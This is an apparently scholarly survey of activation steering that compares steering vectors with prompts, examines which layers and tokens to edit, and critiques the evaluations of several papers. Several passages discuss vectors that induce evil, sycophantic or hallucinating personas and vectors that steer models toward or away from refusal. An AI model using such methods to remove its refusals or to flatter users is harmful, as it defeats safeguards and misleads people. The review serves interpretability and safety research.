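The equal-size assumption fails. In Llama-3.2-3B, instructions to be sycophantic strongly changed the hidden states of some answer tokens at layer 16 and barely affected others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same unevenness with other traits and models. They didn't test the one-direction assumption directly, but they consider it plausible because many earlier experiments found single directions that change a model's behaviour. However, their own results on format instructions suggest it doesn't always hold.

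### Computing a strength for each token

Their replacement model keeps the single direction and drops the equal size. It computes the strength for each token from that token's own hidden state:

h' = h + αλ(h)v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The vectors v and w and the number b are learned. If w·h + b is 3 at a full stop and −2 at the next word, the model adds 3αv at the full stop and nothing at the next word. The user can still adjust the overall strength α.

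The form of λ is motivated by how attention works. An answer token can receive information about the instruction only through attention, and the dot product w·h imitates an attention score, with w as the instruction's key.

A variable strength also escapes a limit of the constant vector, which can't change the distances between hidden states at the layer where it is added. With the replacement model, the difference between two states becomes

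hᵢ − hⱼ + α(λ(hᵢ) − λ(hⱼ))v,

so states can move apart or together along v. Wherever λ is positive, this is a very restricted case of the affine map that Cheng and Kriegeskorte needed to approximate the effect of a new question. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has only 8,193 learned values.

Heyman and Vandeputte used the pipeline for persona vectors to train the model on character traits. For each trait, they combined 20 questions with five instructions that ask for the trait. Ten answers to each combination gave 1,000 examples, and they kept only the coherent answers that showed the trait. They then trained v, w and b to minimise the squared difference between the steered and prompted hidden states at the edited layer and all later layers. An alternative version maximises the probability of the prompted answer instead of matching hidden states.

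The method has two versions, one that edits a single layer and one that edits every layer, with a separate v, w and b for each. The all-layer version can supply what the instruction would have added at each layer, whereas the single-layer version has to make up for all of those additions with one edit.

### Persona traits

A stronger vector usually brings out more of the trait but makes the text less coherent, so Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the strength at which steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones, then compared their trait scores. The table gives averages over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Matched" means trained to match the prompted hidden states.

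| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer, matched | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Per-token strength, one layer, matched | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vector, all layers, matched | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Per-token strength, all layers, matched | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

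In Llama-3.1-8B, the usual difference in means reached less than a third of the prompt's score at equal coherence, while the per-token model applied at all layers slightly exceeded the prompt's score.

The gain has three sources, and per-token strength is the smallest in two of the three models. Training a constant vector to match the prompted states, instead of taking a difference in means, added 14 to 29 points. Editing all layers with constant vectors added another 35 to 41 points. Per-token strength added 9 to 25 points when only one layer was edited, but changed the result by only −3 to +5 points when all layers were. Constant vectors therefore come close to reproducing the prompt's effect if each layer has its own.

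The results depend heavily on how much coherence is required. When Heyman and Vandeputte allowed coherence to fall to 80 out of 100, the difference in means reached 49.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and the per-token model at one layer reached 98.8. A single-layer edit can evidently produce the trait in full, but it loses some fluency that the prompt preserves.

Trained vectors can beat the prompt they imitate because their training data contain only the prompt's successes, whereas the score for prompting also counts its failures. This may explain the vectors' large lead in Qwen2.5-7B, where prompting worked least well. The prompts were also a fixed set of automatically written instructions, so better wording might have raised their score.

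### AxBench

Three traits are a narrow basis for comparison. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, testing 500 concepts for each model and layer, taken from a list of features that sparse autoencoders had found in Google's Gemma models. The steered model has to answer ordinary requests while working the concept into its answer. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

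For the prompting baseline, another language model writes an instruction for each concept, and the instruction goes before the request. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to include references to programming constructs, followed by a request for help making a cake.

Across two Gemma-2 models and two layers in each, prompting averaged 0.894 at steering, compared with 0.615 for LoRA fine-tuning, 0.543 for the best vector method (which learns its vector by training) and 0.239 for difference in means. A direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily make a model write about it. Difference in means had the highest average of all methods at detecting whether a text contained the concept, and linear probes were almost as good at detection but scored only 0.098 at steering.

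The way Wu and colleagues made their contrasting texts probably made difference in means perform worse than it could have. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the answers that contain the concept, the Gemma model wrote those without it, and the two models answered different requests. The vector therefore also contains the difference between the two models' styles.

Heyman and Vandeputte ran their methods on two parts of the benchmark, both of which use layer 20 for single-layer edits:

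| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer, difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Constant vector, one layer, matched | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Per-token strength, one layer, matched | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant vector, all layers, matched | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Per-token strength, all layers, matched | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

In the 9B results, a constant vector at one layer, trained to match prompted hidden states, scored 0.903, far above 0.322. Varying its strength by token did not raise the score. Much of the reason difference in means scored poorly must therefore be the choice of vector. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reach a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders, which had averaged only 0.165 on AxBench but scored close to LoRA with a better procedure for choosing and labelling features.

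The all-layer model outscores prompting only because its responses include more of the concept. On the 2B model, it scored 1.06 for the concept, compared with 0.72 for prompting, but only 1.43 for relevance to the request, compared with 1.76. Both differences were smaller on the 9B model, with 1.20 against 1.06 for the concept and 1.74 against 1.86 for relevance. AxBench also gives vectors an advantage, because it uses half of the requests to pick the best of 14 strengths for each concept before scoring the other half. A prompt has no strength setting, although one could rewrite it to ask for more or less of the concept.

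### Format instructions

The replacement model did less well on format instructions, such as answering in JSON or avoiding commas. Heyman and Vandeputte used twelve types of these instructions from IFEval, which checks compliance with a script, and fixed the strength at 1. Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7% of the time when the instruction was in the prompt and 11.4% of the time when it wasn't. The matched per-token model reached 71.3% at all layers and 47.5% at one layer, while the matched constant vector at one layer reached only 12.8%.

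Heyman and Vandeputte argue that one direction per layer is too simple for some instructions. For several types, training barely reduced the mismatch with the prompted hidden states. Training only to raise the probability of the right answer worked better in those cases. In Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, that switch raised the all-layer per-token model's score from 48.8% to 69.0%, close to the 72.5% reached by prompting. The steered model then behaves much as it would with the prompt, but its internal computation is different.

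The vectors also can't supply the extra information that five of the twelve types need. For example, "include two sections" and "include three sections" are the same type, so they share a vector that can't specify the number. Without those five types, the all-layer per-token model trained on answers beat prompting in three of the four language models, including Phi-3-mini (78.8% to 67.6%). It still trailed prompting in Gemma-2-9B (78.1% to 85.4%).

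Combining the instruction in the prompt with a per-token edit, trained on answers and applied at one layer, worked best. Compliance on all twelve types rose from 72.5% to 89.8% in Phi-3-mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% in Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by about two points in Phi-3-mini and by six in Mistral-7B, but hardly changed in Gemma-2-9B.

### Do the hidden states match?

A vector could produce the same behaviour as a prompt without producing the same hidden states. To check, Heyman and Vandeputte took answers written under the prompt and computed, at each layer, how far the steered states were from the prompted ones:

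error = length of (Δ from the prompt − Δ from the vector) / length of (Δ from the prompt)

An error of 0 means a perfect match, while 1 is what no steering at all would give.

For single-layer edits, the error rose above 1 at the edited layer, meaning that adding the vector left the hidden states further from the prompted ones than no edit would have. A constant vector can do this even when it points in the right direction. Suppose the prompt moves three tokens by 6, 1 and 1 units along v, and the vector moves each of them by 3. The vector moves the first token too little and the other two too much, giving errors of 3/6, 2/1 and 2/1, which average 1.5.

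Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that a constant shift explained the largest share of a prompt's effect, but they measured only the last token of the input and fitted the shift to that token. Their result reflects how much the effect varies between texts, while Heyman and Vandeputte's also reflects how much it varies between tokens. The two results can both be true, since a constant shift may approximate the effect fairly well across texts but poorly across tokens.

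In later layers, the error of the single-layer edits dropped below 1. Heyman and Vandeputte take this as a sign that the model partly corrects the unnatural states. Some of the drop could occur without any correction, because the prompt's own effect grows with depth. If the prompt's changes in the example doubled to 12, 2 and 2 while the vector's stayed at 3, the average error would fall to about 0.58. The pattern across tokens is better evidence for a correction. In two sample answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a constant vector added at layer 16 had produced an uneven pattern by layer 26 that began to resemble the prompt's, so the later layers had evidently redistributed the vector's effect.

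The matched per-token model at all layers came closest to reproducing the prompt's effect. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, its error from layer 10 onwards was lower than that of a different instruction asking for the same trait. This comparison slightly favors the model because it was trained on all five instructions at once, so it probably learned something like their average. An average tends to be closer to each of its members than they are to each other.

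Even a close match doesn't show how the prompt works inside the model. The constant and per-token versions both matched the prompted states well from the early middle layers on, yet their vectors at the same layer pointed in quite different directions. Since training adjusts all the layers together, one layer's vector can make up for another's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found something similar for vectors computed without such training. Vectors built from the same data with seven kinds of prompt had similar effects on average, though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

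### Prompts and vectors as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare prompts and vectors by their effect on the model's output. They propose that both change the model's belief in a hidden concept, such as "I am answering as a narcissist". They infer this belief, meaning the probability that the concept applies, from the model's answers.

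Their model uses Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with evidence. The rule is simplest in log odds, the logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. In that form the prior and the evidence simply add up. Bigelow and colleagues treat worked examples in the prompt as evidence and a steering vector as a change to the prior:

log odds = b + aα + cNᵏ

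Here b is the starting belief, α is the vector's strength, N is the number of examples, and a, c and k are fitted constants. Because k is below 1, each example adds a little less than the one before.

The term aα follows from assuming that the later layers read the concept from the hidden state h with a weighted sum, w·h. Adding αv changes that sum by α(w·v), whatever h contains. The shift is therefore the same for every input, as it would be for a change of prior.

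Adding a constant amount to the log odds of a belief can produce sudden jumps in behaviour. A belief of 1% has log odds of about −4.6. Raising this in steps of 2.3 gives 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%, so the same step can change the belief by 8 percentage points or by 41. The formula also gives the number of examples a vector can replace. With b = −4, c = 1 and k = 0.5, the belief reaches 50% after 16 examples. A vector that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 4.

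Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas in Llama-3.1-8B. The model saw 0 to 128 examples of answers that fitted the persona, then had to say whether it would make a given statement. They built the steering vectors with contrastive activation addition, the difference-in-means method described earlier. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, both in this model and in Llama-3.1-70B.

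The correlation is this high partly because the curves are smooth and many values lie near 0 or 1. A stricter test is to predict the number of examples at which the persona takes over. On that test, the correlation was still 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The formula has limits. When the vector is too strong, the answers approach random guessing, no matter how many examples the prompt contains. Steering had no clear effect in one model, Phi-4-mini. The formula also covers only one concept and its opposite, but *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model towards sadness also changed how strongly it represented anger.

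These results are compatible with those of Heyman and Vandeputte, although one study focuses on what prompts and vectors share and the other on how they differ. Bigelow and colleagues looked at a single yes-or-no token averaged over many questions. In that setting, it does little harm if a vector disturbs tokens that the prompt would not have affected. In a long answer, these disturbances can add up, which may be why constant vectors make long answers less coherent.

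The gains from combining prompts and vectors on format instructions also fit the idea that their effects add, but only roughly. In Gemma-2-9B, compliance was 11.4% with neither, 66.1% with only the single-layer per-token edit trained on answers, and 85.7% with only the prompt. If the two effects added exactly in log odds, compliance with both would be 98.9%, but it was 93.1%. This is a crude check because the figures are averages over many kinds of instruction, and average compliance can be lower than predicted even if the effects add exactly for each kind.

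Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, object that prompts and vectors can't be equivalent inside the model. They prove that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce, essentially because prompts are countable while hidden states lie in a continuous space. The theorem rules out exact equality but doesn't establish how close a prompt can come. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues can still hold as a description of outputs, which can agree even when hidden states differ.

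### Instructions and examples compared

Bigelow and colleagues tested prompts with examples, while Heyman and Vandeputte tested prompts with instructions. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found that these two kinds of prompt mostly don't give a model the same internal representation of a task, at least by the method they used. This suggests that the findings on examples and on instructions are harder to combine.

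That method extracts a function vector, a steering vector assembled from the outputs of a few attention heads. For examples, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts with several worked examples of a task, such as countries and their capitals, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task.
3. In runs on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.
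4. Take the 20 heads with the largest effects over all tasks and add up their average outputs for the task at hand.

Davidson and colleagues adapted this to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Instead of shuffled examples, they used text of similar length and probability that gave no information about the task, including instructions for other tasks. They tested about 50 simple tasks, adding each vector about a third of the way through the model's layers. When the prompt contained no instruction or examples, the vectors made from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so an injected vector can recover a good part of an instruction's effect.

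The models relied on mostly different attention heads for instructions and examples. The top 20 heads for each had only 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Individual heads also mattered less for instructions, which suggests that more heads contribute. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs under the two kinds of prompt were more alike, so the models' processing of instructions and examples may partly converge there.

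Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt, either instructions or examples, and recording those heads' outputs with the other. Heads chosen with instructions were also useful for examples, and choosing with instructions and recording with examples usually worked better than the reverse.

Adding both vectors gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in most models. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked as well, so part of the benefit comes from changing the hidden states by a larger amount. The higher accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the two vectors carry different information.

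A single direction can closely imitate some instructions even if many heads carry out their effect, because all the heads add their outputs to the same residual stream. But Davidson and colleagues' result makes it risky to extend Bigelow and colleagues' formula from examples to instructions. It may also help explain why Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors computed from prompts with many examples had a weaker effect than vectors computed from a single question, when scaled to the same length. If examples and vectors moved the model along the same direction, the extra examples should have done no harm. Bigelow and colleagues also found that the vector's direction changed abruptly when they added the first example, as one would expect if examples brought in a partly different mechanism.

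Davidson and colleagues didn't find a common representation using function vectors, but they point out that this doesn't prove none exists. They mostly used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and tasks with very short answers. They also found that instruction vectors worked much better in models trained to follow instructions than in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Adding vectors from the instruction-trained models to the corresponding base models raised accuracy in three of them almost to the level of the instruction-trained versions. Those three base models could apparently do the tasks, but were worse at turning an instruction into a hidden state that triggers the right task.

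## At which layer should the change be made?

The experiments described so far edit models at very different depths. Davidson and colleagues add function vectors about a third of the way through the layers, Contrastive Prompting changes an early layer such as the fifth of 32, and part of AxBench steers at layer 20 of a 26-layer model. The choice matters because it usually determines both how many layers have shaped the vector and how many remain to act on it.

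### What an edit can reach

Editing the hidden state of token t after layer l changes only that state at layer l. In layers l + 1 to L, the edit can change the states of token t and all later tokens. It can't affect earlier tokens, because each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it.

In a text of T tokens, the number of hidden states that can differ is therefore

1 + (L − l)(T − t + 1).

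In a model with 32 layers and a text of ten tokens, an edit to the fourth token after layer 10 can change 155 states. The same edit after layer 31 can change only 8, and after layer 32 it can change only the edited state.

An edit after the last layer can't influence later tokens through attention, because no attention block remains. It can only shift the scores for the next word, by roughly the same amounts in every context. If this changes the word the model picks, the new word becomes part of the text and affects later tokens. Such an edit has no effect at prompt tokens before the last one, because the model doesn't use its next-word predictions there.

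The formula counts every state an edit can change, even if the change is too small to notice. An early edit passes through more computation, which can spread it and turn it into appropriate behaviour, but can also distort or cancel it.

### ActAdd at different depths

Turner and colleagues tested their wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL, which has 48. At each layer, they had the model write 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" and checked them for words related to weddings. The vector worked even at the first layer. It worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. It became less effective at later layers. Layer 6 is only an eighth of the way through the model, although Turner and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the middle layers are the most effective.

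At the first layer, the vector is the embedding of "weddings" minus that of a blank, so adding it is much like inserting the word in the prompt. All 48 layers can then process it. But the sweep changes both the layer the vector is taken from and the layer it is added to, so it can't separate their effects. Turner and colleagues separated them with transplants, recording a vector at one layer and adding it at another.

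A vector for anger, made from "Anger" and "Calm", works at layer 20 with a strength of 10. Adding the difference between the two words' embeddings at layer 20 instead made the text at most slightly angrier. A difference recorded just before layer 2 had a stronger effect. Some continuations were insulting, while others told the reader "you're a very nice person". The normal vector, recorded at layer 20, had the strongest effect.

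Turner and colleagues conclude that the layers before the 20th build most of the anger direction, and that the first two build a substantial part of it. This fits the wedding result, since a difference in embeddings can work at the first layer if later layers turn it into a more useful direction. When it is added at layer 20, the layers that would do this have already run.

But the vectors also differed in length. Hidden states in GPT-2-XL are much shorter in the early layers than at layer 20, with a large jump in length in the first two layers. If the embedding difference were a tenth as long as the normal vector, adding it at a strength of 10 would shift the hidden states no further than adding the normal vector at a strength of 1. The embedding difference could then fail even if it pointed in exactly the right direction.

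Length is probably a smaller problem for the vector from layer 2. Hidden states in GPT-2-XL grow by about 4.5% per layer on average, which makes them 2.2 times as long after 18 layers. Turner and colleagues also found that the anger vector shrinks relative to the hidden states as depth increases, so the vector presumably grows by less. Rescaling every transplanted vector to the length of the normal one would be a simple control. Without it, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from direction rather than length. The published evidence is also mostly qualitative, with one sample text for the embedding transplant and a short description of the results for layer 2.

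The best layer also seems to depend on the concept. Turner and colleagues found that the "Love" vector worked best at layer 6 and a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23, and they suggest that more abstract concepts need later layers. But they usually searched layers 6 to 24, so both results lie at or near the ends of the range. The conspiracy vector also came from a whole clause, "Bush did 9/11 because", rather than a single word.

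### CAA's layer sweep

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, compared layers more systematically. They built vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and accepting changes to one's own goals, and added each vector at every layer in turn, with strengths of 1 and −1. They measured the effect on 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, the effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours for all seven behaviours. In the 40-layer 13B version, the best layer was usually 14 or 15.

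Panickssery and colleagues plotted the hidden states at the answer letter in two dimensions, using principal component analysis, to see where the model begins to represent the behaviours. The states always separated by letter, A or B, but they began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the layers. This separation sometimes appeared quite suddenly, as for refusal in the 7B model, where it was absent at layer 9 and visible at layer 10. The best steering layers thus come soon after the separation by behaviour appears.

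Panickssery and colleagues also added the vectors from layer 13 at other layers. The vectors worked at many of these, and at some earlier layers they worked even better than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by this point, so changing it has less effect.

This makes sense for multiple-choice questions. A vector for sycophancy doesn't make A or B more likely, provided the letters were balanced when it was made. Later layers have to match the sycophantic answer to its letter, and after that, making the hidden state more sycophantic has little effect. The gradual growth of hidden states is unlikely to explain such a steep drop. In open-ended text, the cut-off may be less sharp because every new word is another chance to express the behaviour.

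A vector may therefore need to be taken from a layer where the behaviour is already well represented, but added at one where the model hasn't yet used it. The strong effect at earlier layers is less certain, though, because a vector from layer 13 is long compared with the hidden states there, so the same strength gives a bigger push.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their main sweep. They used the same strength at every layer, although both the vectors and the hidden states change in length with depth. They warn that this could have skewed the choice of the best layer. For example, a layer that does poorly at a strength of 1 might do well at 3.

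The peak at about 40% of the depth seems to hold for larger versions of Llama 2, at least for refusal. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeated the sweep on the 7B, 13B and 70B models and found peaks at roughly 40% of the depth in each. The peaks for steering towards and away from refusal were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model, and at the same layer in the 70B model.

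The effect was smaller in larger models. Ali and colleagues suspect that a large model's additional layers overwhelm the vector, which would mean that its effect weakens as it passes through more computation. They fitted an exponential curve to the decline, but the curve has three constants and they had only three models, so a close fit is not evidence that the decline is exponential.

### Where a prompt makes its contribution

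Heyman and Vandeputte used two measures to find the layers at which an ordinary written instruction changes the hidden states, for the persona traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The accumulated effect at layer l is the full difference between the hidden states with and without the instruction. The local contribution is what layer l alone adds by attending to the instruction. To isolate it, they ran the layer on the instructed hidden states but replaced the states of the instruction's tokens with those from an uninstructed run.

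Both measures were larger in absolute terms in later layers, and for a given model they looked very similar for all three traits. Layers that made local contributions at many tokens alternated with layers that added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. The large local contributions stopped around the layer where the accumulated effect began to level off.

According to Heyman and Vandeputte, this point matches the layer that earlier work had picked for single-layer steering. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the chosen layer was the last one with a high local contribution, or the one after it. A plausible reason is that a single edit has to stand in for everything the instruction adds across all layers. An edit at the point where the instruction has made most of its contribution can include nearly all of that contribution in one vector and still leave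 later layers to act on it.

The match in eight of nine combinations of model and trait is weaker evidence than it sounds. The earlier work, by Chen and colleagues, did not test Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three models, and Heyman and Vandeputte say elsewhere that they steered it at layer 16. Only the other six combinations have an independently chosen layer, and those choices vary little, with layer 16 for all three traits in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 20, 20 and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. A match is also more likely because either of two adjacent layers counts. If the pattern holds for more models and traits, it could narrow the search for a layer without any steering runs.

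### How the hidden states change with depth

In a typical language model, the first and last layers change the hidden states far more than the layers between. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle between each token's hidden states before and after every layer. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the first and last layers turned the hidden states by nearly 90 degrees, while the layers in between turned them by around 26 degrees each. This held for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the exceptions seem to be the first tokens of documents, whose states hardly change in the middle of the network. The lengths of the hidden states also changed a lot at both ends and little per layer in between.

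A layer can turn a hidden state by almost 90 degrees without erasing it. If a state has length 1 and the layer adds an update of length 10 at right angles to it, the sum points 84 degrees away from the original state. The sum still contains all of the original, which is small compared with the update. This may partly explain why the embedding difference did so little at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL.

The hidden states turn by a small, similar amount from layer to layer, which also helps explain why neighbouring middle layers often give similar results and why a vector from layer 13 still works a few layers away. It doesn't explain why the vector's effect drops around layer 17, because the model could suddenly start using the hidden states differently even while they change gradually.

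Liu and colleagues found that the average turn in the middle layers is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. In a model twice as deep, the average turn is about half as large. So when comparing models of different sizes, it makes more sense to identify a layer by its share of the total depth than by its number.

### Are the middle layers the best place?

Researchers often recommend the middle layers, partly because these tend to give the best general-purpose representations. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's output as a text embedding on 32 MTEB benchmark tasks. They tested several kinds of model, including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues think these layers balance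 keeping useful information with discarding noise.

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) reviews similar findings for language, image and video models. It also cites evidence that shallow layers are enough for simple tasks, while complex abstractions need deeper ones. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' suggestion about love and conspiracy theories.

But a good layer for reading information out isn't necessarily a good layer for changing behaviour, just as good detectors in AxBench could be poor at steering. Sentence embeddings themselves show how far apart the two can be, since Contrastive Prompting makes its change at layer 5 and reads the result at layer 27. The advice therefore has to be tested on steering itself:

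| What the vector steers | Model | Layer used | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding topic | GPT-2-XL | 6 | 13% |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-2-XL | 23 | 48% |
| Seven behaviours, multiple choice | Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 | 41% |
| Seven behaviours, multiple choice | Llama 2 13B Chat | 14–15 | 35–38% |
| Evil, sycophancy, hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 50% |
| Evil, sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 71% |
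| Bullet lists | Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 21% |
| Highlighted sections | Gemma-2-9B | 39 | 93% |
| Answer in capital letters | Phi-3-mini | 27 | 84% |
| Answer in capital letters | Mistral-7B | 29 | 91% |
| Answer in capital letters | Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 46% |

The layers for the format instructions are the ones Heyman and Vandeputte used, which had worked best for an earlier method by Stolfo and colleagues. For most character traits and behaviours, the best layer is between about a third and 70% of the way through the model. Outside that group, some of the best layers are clearly earlier or later.

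The capital-letters instruction may work best at late layers because capitalisation only affects how words are written, so an edit near the output can raise the scores of capitalised tokens with little further computation. But this doesn't explain why the same instruction worked best at layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-9B, the best layers for bullet lists and highlighted sections are 30 layers apart, although both only require inserting certain symbols. Some of these choices may be noise. Several other format instructions, including answering in JSON, have a best layer at exactly half the depth in all four models, so that layer looks more like a default than the result of four separate searches.

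For a single behaviour, the best layer can vary just as much between models. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which studies a curvature-based variant of steering, reports that refusal worked best at layer 20 in a Qwen model, layer 10 in a Llama model and layer 8 in a Mistral model. For sentiment, the best layers were 21, 16 and 15, in the same order. The best layer was defined as the one where the vector pushed the fewest inputs the wrong way. Even there, the share pushed the wrong way was 0% for sentiment in Qwen, 71% for refusal in Qwen and at least 25% in every other case. The exact best layer means little when a vector fails that often at every layer.

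All this supports the middle layers as a place to start searching, especially for character traits. It doesn't support using them without a search.

### Choosing a layer without fitting to noise

Trying every layer and keeping the best one tends to exaggerate the result. Suppose a model has 32 layers, a change at any of them has a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each layer on 50 yes-or-no questions. Each score then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 scores would be about 15 points too high on average. With 300 questions per layer, it would be about 6 points too high. In practice the exaggeration is smaller, because the researcher tests every layer on the same questions and neighbouring layers behave alike.

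The usual way to avoid overstating the effect is to choose the layer on one set of questions and measure the effect on another. Panickssery and colleagues kept their 50 test questions separate from those used to build the vectors, but used them both to compare layers and to measure the reported effect at layer 13. The reported effects may therefore be slightly too large. The choice of layer is probably sound, since the best layer was nearly the same for seven behaviours.

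Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applies a stricter procedure to CAA, using the same seven behaviours and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

1. Split the questions for each behaviour into three sets. For sycophancy, 900 build the vector, 300 serve for validation and 300 for the final test.
2. Build a vector at every layer, add it with strengths of 1 and −1, and find the layer where the two results differ most on the validation questions.
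3. Take the nine layers centred on that one and try nine strengths from −2 to 2 at each.
4. For each of these layers, add its largest gain in the wanted direction to its largest gain in the opposite direction. Choose the layer with the highest total.
5. Choose the strength at that layer, then fix both and run the test questions. A bad result doesn't lead to a new choice.

The settings with the largest gains on the validation questions generally had the largest gains on the test questions too. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Rank correlation depends only on order, so it could be just as high if all the gains had shrunk by a similar proportion on the test questions.

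Step 3 partly solves the problem that Panickssery and colleagues identified, because each of the nine layers can have its own best strength. Step 2 still uses the same strength everywhere, so it could centre the search on the wrong layers. Raj also defines a relative strength that makes layers easier to compare:

η = length of αv / average length of a hidden state at that layer.

If a vector has length 2 and hidden states have an average length of 10 at one layer and 40 at another, α = 1 gives η = 0.2 at the first and 0.05 at the second. Raj reports η for the chosen settings but doesn't use it for the first scan. Using the same η at every layer would make that scan fairer.

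Even with held-out data, it's safer to pick a layer whose neighbours also work well than one that stands out alone. Hidden states change gradually across the middle layers, so an isolated peak in performance may well be due to chance.

Some recent methods try to avoid the sweep. *TopoSteer* (2026) scores each layer using only the hidden states already recorded to build the vector, without any steering runs. It treats the differences between positive and negative examples as points and measures the total length of the shortest network that joins them. A few outliers can distort the score by making this network long, so the method also reports the longest link's share of the total. The score also describes only the hidden states at a layer, so it can't show whether the layers above will use the change.

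*Where to Steer* (2026) trains a small network to predict the best layer from each prompt, then adds the vector at that layer instead of using one layer for all inputs. For comparison, it also chooses a single fixed layer using "oracle" vectors, each made from a known good answer and a known bad answer to the same input. The paper reports that choosing a layer for each input steers better than the fixed layer, but the predictor needs training data and could fail on unfamiliar prompts.

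### Editing several layers

Changing many layers avoids having to pick one. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments on persona traits, it also brought the effect of constant vectors much closer to that of a prompt.

The obvious way to do this, adding the ordinary difference vector at every layer, counts the early contributions several times. Suppose an instruction adds c₁, c₂ and c₃ at three successive layers, and the layers otherwise just pass these on. The differences recorded after each layer are

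d₁ = c₁, d₂ = c₁ + c₂, d₃ = c₁ + c₂ + c₃.

Adding all three gives 3c₁ + 2c₂ + c₃, while the instruction gives c₁ + c₂ + c₃. A lower strength can reduce the total, but the early contributions will still have too much weight. *TopoSteer* adds the full difference vector at each layer it selects, so it has the same problem.

Adding only the increases (d₁, d₂ − d₁ and d₃ − d₂) gives the right total in this simple case. In a real model, later layers also respond to the earlier edits, so adding the increases may still overshoot. Heyman and Vandeputte deal with this by training the vectors for all layers together.

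Editing more layers can also do more damage. In tests on format instructions, the prompt contained no instruction, and the per-token edits were trained on correct answers. Editing all layers instead of one raised Gemma-2-9B's compliance from 66.1% to 71.9% but lowered its coherence score from 95.5 to 82.3. In Mistral-7B, it lowered both compliance, from 62.7% to 61.1%, and coherence, from 87.6 to 84.1.

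## At which tokens should the change be made?

ActAdd edits hidden states at one place in the prompt, and contrastive activation addition edits them at every token of the answer. Both methods can steer a model. The prompt edit is made before the model starts generating the answer, so it affects the answer mainly through the keys and values that the model stores while processing the prompt.

### What the model stores

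A token can't receive information from later tokens, so the model computes its keys and values once and caches them. To generate each new token, the model runs only the most recent token through its layers and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache.

Take a prompt of five tokens, P1 to P5, and an answer of two, G1 and G2. The model first runs all five prompt tokens through the layers, fills the cache, and picks G1 from the final hidden state of P5. Then it runs G1 through the layers and picks G2 from the result. If the answer continues, it runs G2 in the same way. Suppose that someone adds αv after layer 10 at some of these tokens:

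| Tokens edited | Changed directly | Changed only through attention | Effect on the choice of G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt token | P1 | P2–P5, G1, G2 | through attention |
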